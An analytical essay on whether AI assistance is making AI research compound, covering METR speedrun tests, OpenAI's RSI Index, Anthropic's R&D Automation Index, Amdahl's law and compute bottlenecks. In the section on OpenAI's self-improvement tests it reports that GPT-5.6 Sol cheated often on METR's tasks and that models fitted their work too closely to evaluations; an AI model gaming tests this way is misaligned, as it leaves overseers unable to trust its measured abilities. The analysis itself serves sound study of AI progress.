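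Someone who thinks AI research is compounding can accept all these discounts and still argue that every measure, however biased, points upward. This is a strong argument. The developers who took part in both of METR's trials went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects from each new generation of tools, while He and colleagues found gains within individual developers. Some of the biases even hide gains, such as the absence of enthusiasts from METR's second trial. Errors are unlikely to explain all of these results, so AI has probably contributed something.

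But the measures are not independent of each other. An agent that writes a lot of code raises the number of lines, commits and pull requests, and probably also makes its user feel more productive. Measures closer to results do not all rise. Use of new apps, for example, is flat. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and they have little reason to publish flat ones.

The larger problem is that agreement about direction does not show whether the gains compound. That depends on how much each new generation of AI adds, and METR's survey has one of the few series that use the same question throughout. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would have been without AI, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The multiple therefore rose 54 percent in the first year and is forecast to rise 25 percent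 in the second. Respondents expect the gains to keep growing, but more slowly, though they may be wrong about the coming year.

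## How much of the research AI can do itself

Researchers who report getting more done with AI are describing work they and the model did together. To find out how much the model contributes, several organisations have given models research tasks and compared their results with people's. The tasks range from speeding up a short program to running a whole research project.

### Making training code faster

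Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

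Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up is not a real-world training speed-up, and that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that can become 52 times as fast was very slow to begin with. The figure therefore doesn't establish a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithmic efficiency, reducing the compute that training needs. The comparison between models is more useful. Claude improved greatly at this kind of task within a year, and it now does far more than a skilled person does in a working day.

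The code behind a laboratory's largest training runs has much less room for improvement, because specialists have already worked hard on it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of how agents do on such code. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set accuracy in the shortest time. METR (2026) found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Developers have since used Muon, a training method invented for the contest, in much larger models.

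In July 2026 METR ran agents on this contest, starting from record 78, to find their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a one percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents' horizons fell between zero and about $3,000.

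GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains came from lucky timings and vanished when METR reran their final code. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer praised one low-level optimisation but considered most of the other ideas to be parameter tweaking. METR values the total human effort in the contest at about $250,000, so a horizon of $3,000 is a little over 1 percent of that.

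OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test on a single chip, scored by how much the model reduces training time. GPT‑5.6 Sol reduced it by 9.69 percent, the smaller Terra by 14.5 percent, and the best human solution by 72.38 percent. OpenAI takes the human figure from a speedrun record of November 2024, which built on earlier records, so the test compares the models with months of collective work.

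| Test | Starting code | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Slow code with a lot of room for improvement | 52 times as fast | 4 times as fast in four to eight hours |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A small training program | 1.17 times as fast | 3.6 times as fast |
| METR, July 2026 | Code that people had already made about 31 times as fast | 1.015 times as fast | About $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent |

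An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily produce ten times the gain if a company runs it ten times. METR explains why with a model based on picking apples. An agent can reach only the low branches, so its first run strips them and a second run finds little left. People can reach higher, so they keep making progress on larger budgets. A better agent can reach apples that the old one couldn't. A feedback loop depends mainly on how much further each new model reaches, and a large first harvest is weak evidence of that.

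METR tested none of the models released from the summer onward, and newer agents seem to make better use of a large budget. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure work published in November, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total chip-hours. If agents found only the easy improvements, the short runs should have done just as well. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons across GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, including all four on whole systems. The best of four short runs did slightly better than one long run on operators, the small building blocks of a model's calculations.

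### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI's RSI Index covers a wider range of tasks. The table gives the scores OpenAI published with the index for its old and new flagship models.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
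| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model in five hours on one chip | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | All of the above, with weights OpenAI has not explained | 41.7% | 57.9% |

These four separate scores are a better guide than the index, which is not a plain average of them. Luna, the smallest GPT‑5.6 model, scored lower than GPT‑5.5 on three of the four tests but 0.2 points higher on the index.

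The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. It uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. An agent that finds such a bug quickly saves the researcher's time and the compute that a faulty experiment would waste. Sol failed on a large share of the bugs.

Sol's score more than doubled on kernels, where a program can check correctness and speed. OpenAI had also specifically trained GPT‑5.6 to write kernels. The gain was smaller on PostTrainBench Lite, where the agent has to choose its own data and training methods. A full score on that test means matching a version of the model that its developers had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI found that its models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. Giving them more time to reason sometimes hurt their results, because they fitted their work too closely to the evaluation.

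OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT‑5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D, though it could not base this on Sol's time horizon. Sol cheated so often on the tasks that METR did not consider the measurement robust, and it relied on other test results and incident reports from OpenAI instead. (Anthropic's own threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.)

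These verdicts do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, which does not require full automation.

### Savings that return to the system

OpenAI reports that Sol has rewritten the kernels that run the company's models for customers, and that these rewrites, together with broader kernel improvements, have cut serving costs by 20 percent.

Sol also improved its own draft model. A draft model is a small model that predicts the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Each correct prediction saves the large model a slow step. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It started and monitored the training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

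This is literally feedback, and we can estimate its size. If the draft-model gain comes on top of the 20 percent saving, the same chips produce about 44 percent more text (1.25 times 1.15). If coding agents make up 5 percent of research spending, then by the growth-accounting rule, 44 percent more output from their chips adds a little under 2 percent to research effort. If they make up 20 percent, it adds about 7.5 percent.

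The chips OpenAI no longer needs to serve customers could matter more. If customers use half of the company's compute, as in 2025, a 20 percent saving on that half frees a tenth of the total. Moving all of that tenth to research would increase research compute by a fifth and, with salaries at a third of spending, raise research effort by about 13 percent. OpenAI would probably sell part of the freed compute instead, since it has more demand than it can serve.

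It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. Engineers look for ways to cut serving costs with every release, and OpenAI has not compared Sol's savings with what engineers used to find without AI.

The loop continues only if the next model also finds savings, and there is some evidence that it can. An unofficial summary of an earlier launch, daniliants-com.pages.dev's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, credits OpenAI's agents with speeding up token generation by more than 20 percent through better load balancing. If that is accurate, two models in a row found sizeable gains in different parts of the system. Each new chip or model design also needs new kernels, which creates more room for improvement.

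METR found that the average improvement per speedrun record had held steady since January 2025. It also found, more speculatively, that the human effort behind each record had held steady. This surprised METR, which had expected each improvement to take more effort than the last. By February 2026, three AI systems had also set records. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of them, gives their gains as 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Each system improved on a record that was already hard to beat, but together they saved less than 4 percent of the training time.

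However, the chip limits how fast kernels can run. Growth would accelerate only if the savings got larger or arrived more often, since savings of about the same size at regular intervals would contribute steady growth. OpenAI expects the pace of such optimisations to accelerate, but one or two releases are too few to tell whether it will.

### Choosing the next experiment

Optimising a program is easier when someone else has chosen the goal. Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to judge well which problem to work on, which experiment to run and what to conclude from it.

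Anthropic tested part of this on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. It picked Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

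But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions in half of all decisions only if researchers went wrong in about two-thirds of them, which seems unlikely at a leading laboratory.

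The model could still be useful as a second opinion. But researchers do not know at the time whether they are about to take a detour, and they would have to tell the model's good objections from its bad ones. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in about five months is a real improvement on a fixed set of decisions, though a Claude model judged all of them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer test, compares models with human experts on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or tuning an existing model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent does all the programming, so the score depends less on coding skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt became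 the human standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time an expert and a model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in METR's speedrun test, reached only 0.84.

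Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. This is some of the most direct evidence for compounding, because experimental compute is one of the main inputs to research, and a multiplier that doubled every three months would grow much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months.

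However, the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in this way. Relative to the experts, it has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows down. An expert might spend the last 20 hours making tiny improvements, so a model that is only slightly better can pass the expert's final score early and save those hours. A laboratory with many such problems would benefit greatly from the saved compute. The slower trend is more relevant to a laboratory that needs a better answer than its own experts can find.

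Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that the AI systems submitted. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, and none among about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so these results don't prove that models cannot invent. About 72 percent of the experts' submissions combined published methods, 20 percent followed a known recipe and 8 percent changed part of an existing method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea.

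In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts worked more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. The agents in METR's speedrun test made the same mistake, which at a laboratory can lead to a false improvement being used in an expensive training run.

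Every task also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks and gave the models only a description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts still had the score. But a model's ability to build its own measure of progress is worth watching, because laboratories don't start with the right score for a better frontier model. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on.

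### Whole projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents ran an entire research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0 percent, for a result no better than the weak supervisor could achieve alone, to 100 percent, for one that matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents that shared findings as they worked reached 97 percent.

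The agents worked for 800 hours between them and used about $18,000 of compute, while two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours. This difference weakens the comparison only somewhat, because being able to run many agents at once is one of the advantages of AI. The agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products, which weakens it. A method that works only on the test problem doesn't improve the next model, so it doesn't strengthen the loop, however high its score. This problem could affect human research too, but agents that run hundreds of hours of experiments against a single score have many chances to find methods that improve only that score.

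### Work under supervision

Most AI research with agents still involves a person who sets the task and steps in when something goes wrong. OpenAI used an automated classifier to estimate how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Success rates generally rose across task lengths between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

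So agents completed fewer than half of these longer tasks alone, however high their overall success rate was. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If difficult tasks are harder to classify, leaving out these tasks may make the agents look better than they are.

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with the intervention rates, because the definition does not require the system to succeed every time or without help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the system to a layer of parallel workers around researchers who decide what needs doing.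 The claim would mean more if OpenAI published a success rate for the tasks that would take a researcher a few days.

Anthropic's figures look better than OpenAI's, but they don't show which company's agents need less help, because OpenAI sorts its tasks by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they are. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But a Claude model made that judgement, and the mix of tasks changes as people learn what to hand over.

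In September Anthropic also introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI R&D Claude leads. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
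- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution by itself.

Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did this work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

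Claude rated its own part in the work, which is an obvious weakness. If it was too generous by a constant amount, the level would be too high but the trend might still be roughly right. The trend would be less reliable if the evidence changed, for example because agents now write more of the records that Claude reads. People had also adapted their work to Claude by July, so the list of tasks may include jobs that they would never have bothered to do by hand.

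The rise from under 1 to 26 percent also depends partly on where the threshold is set. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement can add a whole group of tasks that were just below that level. At least 64 percent of the work was at AL3 in August. If much of it is close to AL4, another modest improvement could take the index past 50 percent within months. People would then direct much less of the work step by step. That would greatly change how the company operates, but its models might still be improving at the same rate.

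Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its own staff's. If they rated a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers, their disagreements with Claude would show how far to trust the 26 percent figure.

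## Why faster researchers need not mean faster progress

Suppose outside evaluators confirmed that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D. Anthropic's progress would still depend on how long the rest of the work takes. Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a share f of a job becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

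1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Say a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel used in training Gemini models by 23 percent, according to Cunningham and Shetty (2026) in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Whitfill and Wu report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that training time fell by only about 1 percent. If the whole saving came from that kernel, the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time.

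Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law too. As its staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. They also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

But when a step becomes a bottleneck, people also put more effort into speeding it up. If engineers spend 80 percent of their time writing code and 20 percent reviewing it, and writing becomes ten times faster, review takes up 71 percent of the time that remains. Halving the review time would have sped up the old process by only 11 percent, but it speeds up the new one by 56 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer is an example of this effort. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or other checks to find.

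The limit of 5 therefore holds only while the slow part stays at 20 percent of the original work. If AI could also do half of that part, the limit would rise to 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which research needs many complementary tasks, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as technology improves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones likewise separates the share of tasks that AI performs from how productive it is at them. In the 100-day project, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.8 if AI does its 80 percent of the work 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster. It rises from 3.6 to 5.3 if AI stays at 10 times faster but does 90 percent of the work.

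### When experiments run short

Automating the remaining human tasks would not create more chips for experiments. Amdahl's law applies when a project still needs every step, but researchers can sometimes think harder and run fewer experiments. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula is

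R = [w × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight of compute is w. When σ = 1, the formula becomes E^w × L^(1 − w). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits research effort.

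The table shows research effort when labour grows, experimental compute stays fixed and both have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu work out how a feedback loop would depend on σ if AI could fully replace human researchers while computing power stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit when s + p exceeds 1, where s is the effect of past ideas on discovery and p is the response of discovery to research effort. If σ is exactly 1, p counts only in proportion to the weight of labour. If σ is below 1, extra agents eventually add almost nothing, so s alone would have to exceed 1. Studies of real industries put s well below 1.

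With s at 0.5, p at 0.7 and equal weights, the total is 1.2 when labour and compute are good substitutes, 0.85 when σ is 1, and falls towards 0.5 when they are complements. The same agents could produce self-sustaining acceleration or a temporary burst depending on σ, which has little to do with how clever they are.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies did as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. They gathered 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

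This estimate treats all research compute alike. But a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so Whitfill and Wu also counted experiments relative to the size of the models each company was training. Frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not do without such experiments. On this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

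The contradiction remained in most of the checks. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This moved it from substitutes to complements, though it is too close to the dividing line of 1 to be sure which is right.

The data are also thin. Headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu assume a constant one-to-three ratio of research to training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so they assumed one of the inputs they wanted to study. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

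Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. It is still unclear whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

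Doubling labour may be too small a change for such a survey. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33, 41 or 46 percent at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2, and few managers could tell these increases apart. A tenfold increase in labour would make the differences much larger, although no manager has experienced one.

### Getting more from each experiment

Agents can also make experiments less scarce. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from runs a thousandth as large, they can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size run. If agents could make reliable predictions from even smaller runs, researchers could do more useful experiments with the same chips.

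Agents could also choose better experiments. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that how much AI helps here depends on whether ideas follow a pattern. If good ideas resemble each other, a capable model can skip most of the bad ones, but when quality is random, someone has to test every idea and intelligence does not help. AI research has some pattern, since on some test tasks the best model already matches an expert's score with less than half the computing time.

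Better kernels and fewer idle chips have a similar effect. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour alone raises research effort to 1.8 times its old level. If agents also double the number of useful experiments per chip, effort rises to 3.3 times its old level. I think such gains are the strongest reply to the compute objection, because they raise effort even if labour and experiments are complements.

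It works less well when the gain is a more efficient way to train models, because that reduces the compute needed for small and large runs alike. If the company uses the saved compute to train a more capable frontier model, its research compute is enough for no more near-frontier runs than before.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments on small models can also mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important improvements look modest in small models but bring larger gains in large ones.

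An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying their separate effects had given a prediction of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Savings that agents find one at a time will probably overlap too.

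Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, reaching a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

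Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from buying chips, which let companies benefit more from methods they already had. If training compute stopped growing, this source of progress would end, however many agents a company ran. Compute growth is not guaranteed. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

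The factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. It cites an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

A new method that works best at large scale could still help a laboratory that already trains enormous models, and the laboratory would get the full benefit straight away, without more compute. But such a method is hard to find, because it might give mediocre results in every test small enough to run thousands of times.

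### The easy gains go first

Agents have so far done best at finding improvements that show up in tests that need little compute. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days trying to make a small language model train faster. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most adjusted settings, and one kind only changed the random seed.

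The apple-picking model that METR used to explain its speedrun results comes from Cunningham and Shetty, who express it as a formula. The share of improvements that remain unfound is

λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where λ is the share within agents' reach. Human effort is h and agent effort is a, each multiplied by the speed at which it finds improvements.

If λ is 0.6 and people do nothing, agents find 38 percent of all the improvements with the first unit of effort, 14 percent with the second and 5 percent with the third. If agents search five times as fast as people for the same money, the company should stop paying for agents once they have found about 83 percent of the improvements they can reach, and spend all further money on people until a better model arrives.

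In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the speed of human work. Many earlier models of automated research instead assume that better AI raises the speed permanently. From a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that one agent search on a well-studied problem was worth between a week and a month of professional work as of March 2026.

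The jumps could still add up to fast progress, because companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve. The model leaves out this effect of human discoveries and the help that agents give to people. Cunningham and Shetty show that agents could sustain the loop by themselves if each doubling of their time horizon led to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it would depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which is unknown.

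### Data and practice

Better training methods may be less important than better training data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against acceleration. They regard better filtering of pretraining data as a one-time gain, but think AI might help produce more data for post-training. They also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck.

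In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most jobs the right training data do not exist. Models can learn programming from finished code, but negotiators and company directors mostly leave descriptions of what they did. Simulated practice is not an easy substitute, because a model needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.

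Some skills in AI research are also hard to learn from records, such as running an enormous computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects. Reed estimates in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC filmed and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data for a first attempt, which would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, says a shortage of human experts already limits how quickly it can build them.

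Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. People learn from far less data than current models need, so he expects automated researchers to find ways for models to learn more efficiently. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate problems, check the answers and train on the correct ones. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and can afford more.

Davidson's reply is most convincing for the work the algorithm loop needs, since much of AI research consists of code and measurable results. Reed's argument is stronger against the idea that such a loop would quickly produce expertise in everything else.

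### Losses on each trip round the loop

In Interconnects, Lambert calls the combined effect of such frictions "lossy self-improvement". Models help to build their successors, but the process loses efficiency as companies add more agents and compute. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks a day. He also says that over 90 percent of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which researchers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent may therefore reach most of the target performance and still leave most of the difficult work undone.

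Progress can still accelerate despite these losses. If friction removes 20 percent of a loop's strength, a loop at 1.5 falls to 1.2 and still sustains itself, but one at 1.1 falls to 0.88, which is too weak to do so. AI may also take over some of the supervision that now limits how many agents a person can use. Lambert himself accepts that better infrastructure permanently increases the rate and scale of experiments.

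People who expect an intelligence explosion often also allow for large losses. A commenter on Lambert's 2025 essay in Interconnects thinks a rapid explosion is likely, but expects only about a threefold speed-up from fully automating research engineering. The commenter's summary of AI 2027 puts the speed-up at 25-fold once AI can do all AI research, with the equivalent of about eight million workers. So the two sides disagree about how much speed-up remains after the losses, and about whether AI can take over the work that now causes them.

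### Signs of a bottleneck

Longer waits are the most direct sign that agents' extra output is piling up. A laboratory could report how long finished code waits for review and how long planned experiments wait for chips. But a short review queue can mislead, because people may be reviewing a smaller share of the code, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Another sign is a fall in the share of ideas that researchers test. Anthropic already has more ideas than it can pursue, but this is harmless if its staff and models discard the bad ones. A rising success rate among the experiments it runs would suggest that it is choosing better. If the rate stays flat while the backlog grows, good ideas are probably going untested along with bad ones.

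Compute per result may be the most useful measure, if a "result" is an improvement that survives testing at full scale and enters a released model. A rise could mean that the easy gains are gone or that useful experiments have to be larger. Either way, a company would need more and more chips to keep improving its models at the same rate. If compute per result fell while at least as many improvements of similar size reached released models, that would be good evidence that agents are easing the shortage of experiments.

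## Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI research is compounding, models should eventually improve faster than they used to, and by more than new chips and new staff can explain.

To check whether AI progress has sped up, we need a measure of capability whose points mean much the same from year to year. We can then fit a line to the models that came out before AI could have helped much with research, and see whether later models rise above it and, if so, when that began. We also have to subtract the gains that growth in outside inputs would have produced anyway.

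Steady exponential growth in compute and efficiency appears as a roughly straight line on an index like the ECI. A one-off speed-up makes the line steeper once, after which it is straight again. Self-sustaining acceleration would keep making it steeper.

### Two bends at two companies

According to Epoch AI, AI progress sped up in April 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to count as another acceleration.

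Coding agents came too late to cause the change in 2024. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, popst, says they came at least 18 months after it, and doubts that AI sped up anyone at a lab before models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. The pace of progress has evidently already doubled without help from agents.

| Period | Models | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2024 | The best ECI score starts to rise nearly twice as fast | Claude Code does not appear until February 2025 |
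| From about October 2025 | Anthropic's own models start to improve about twice as fast | The first models that clearly help researchers have just appeared |
| January to July 2026 | The best ECI score keeps roughly to its post-2024 pace | OpenAI's share of research compute for internal coding inference grows 100-fold |
| July to October 2026 | Anthropic finishes unreleased models that score well above its old trend | Daily agent spending by OpenAI's median researcher grows about 15-fold |

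The change at Anthropic in late 2025 is the best candidate for an effect of agents, but there is another possible explanation. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. They sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and on the sparse data available, their trend looks roughly straight before and after. If the frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. So Anthropic may have got its gain from large-scale training on reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

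Whether Claude Mythos Preview looks like a speed-up depends on which trend it is compared with. In his May 2026 review, Todd noted that outside estimates put it on Epoch AI's post-2024 trend, with a score of about 161 or slightly less. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale. Mythos Preview was therefore well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but about level with the industry's trend. One would expect this if Anthropic had fallen behind and was catching up.

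### When the tasks are too short

METR's time horizons are also growing faster. According to Anthropic, they have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This fits the ECI well. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam's guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and at 8 points a year, every seven and a half months.

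If the pace doubled again, to 30 points a year, the horizon would double every two months. METR could not detect this with its tasks at the 50 percent success rate, because the longest takes a skilled person about 30 hours and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. A model that completes almost every task in the set has a long horizon, but the set has too few harder tasks to measure how long.

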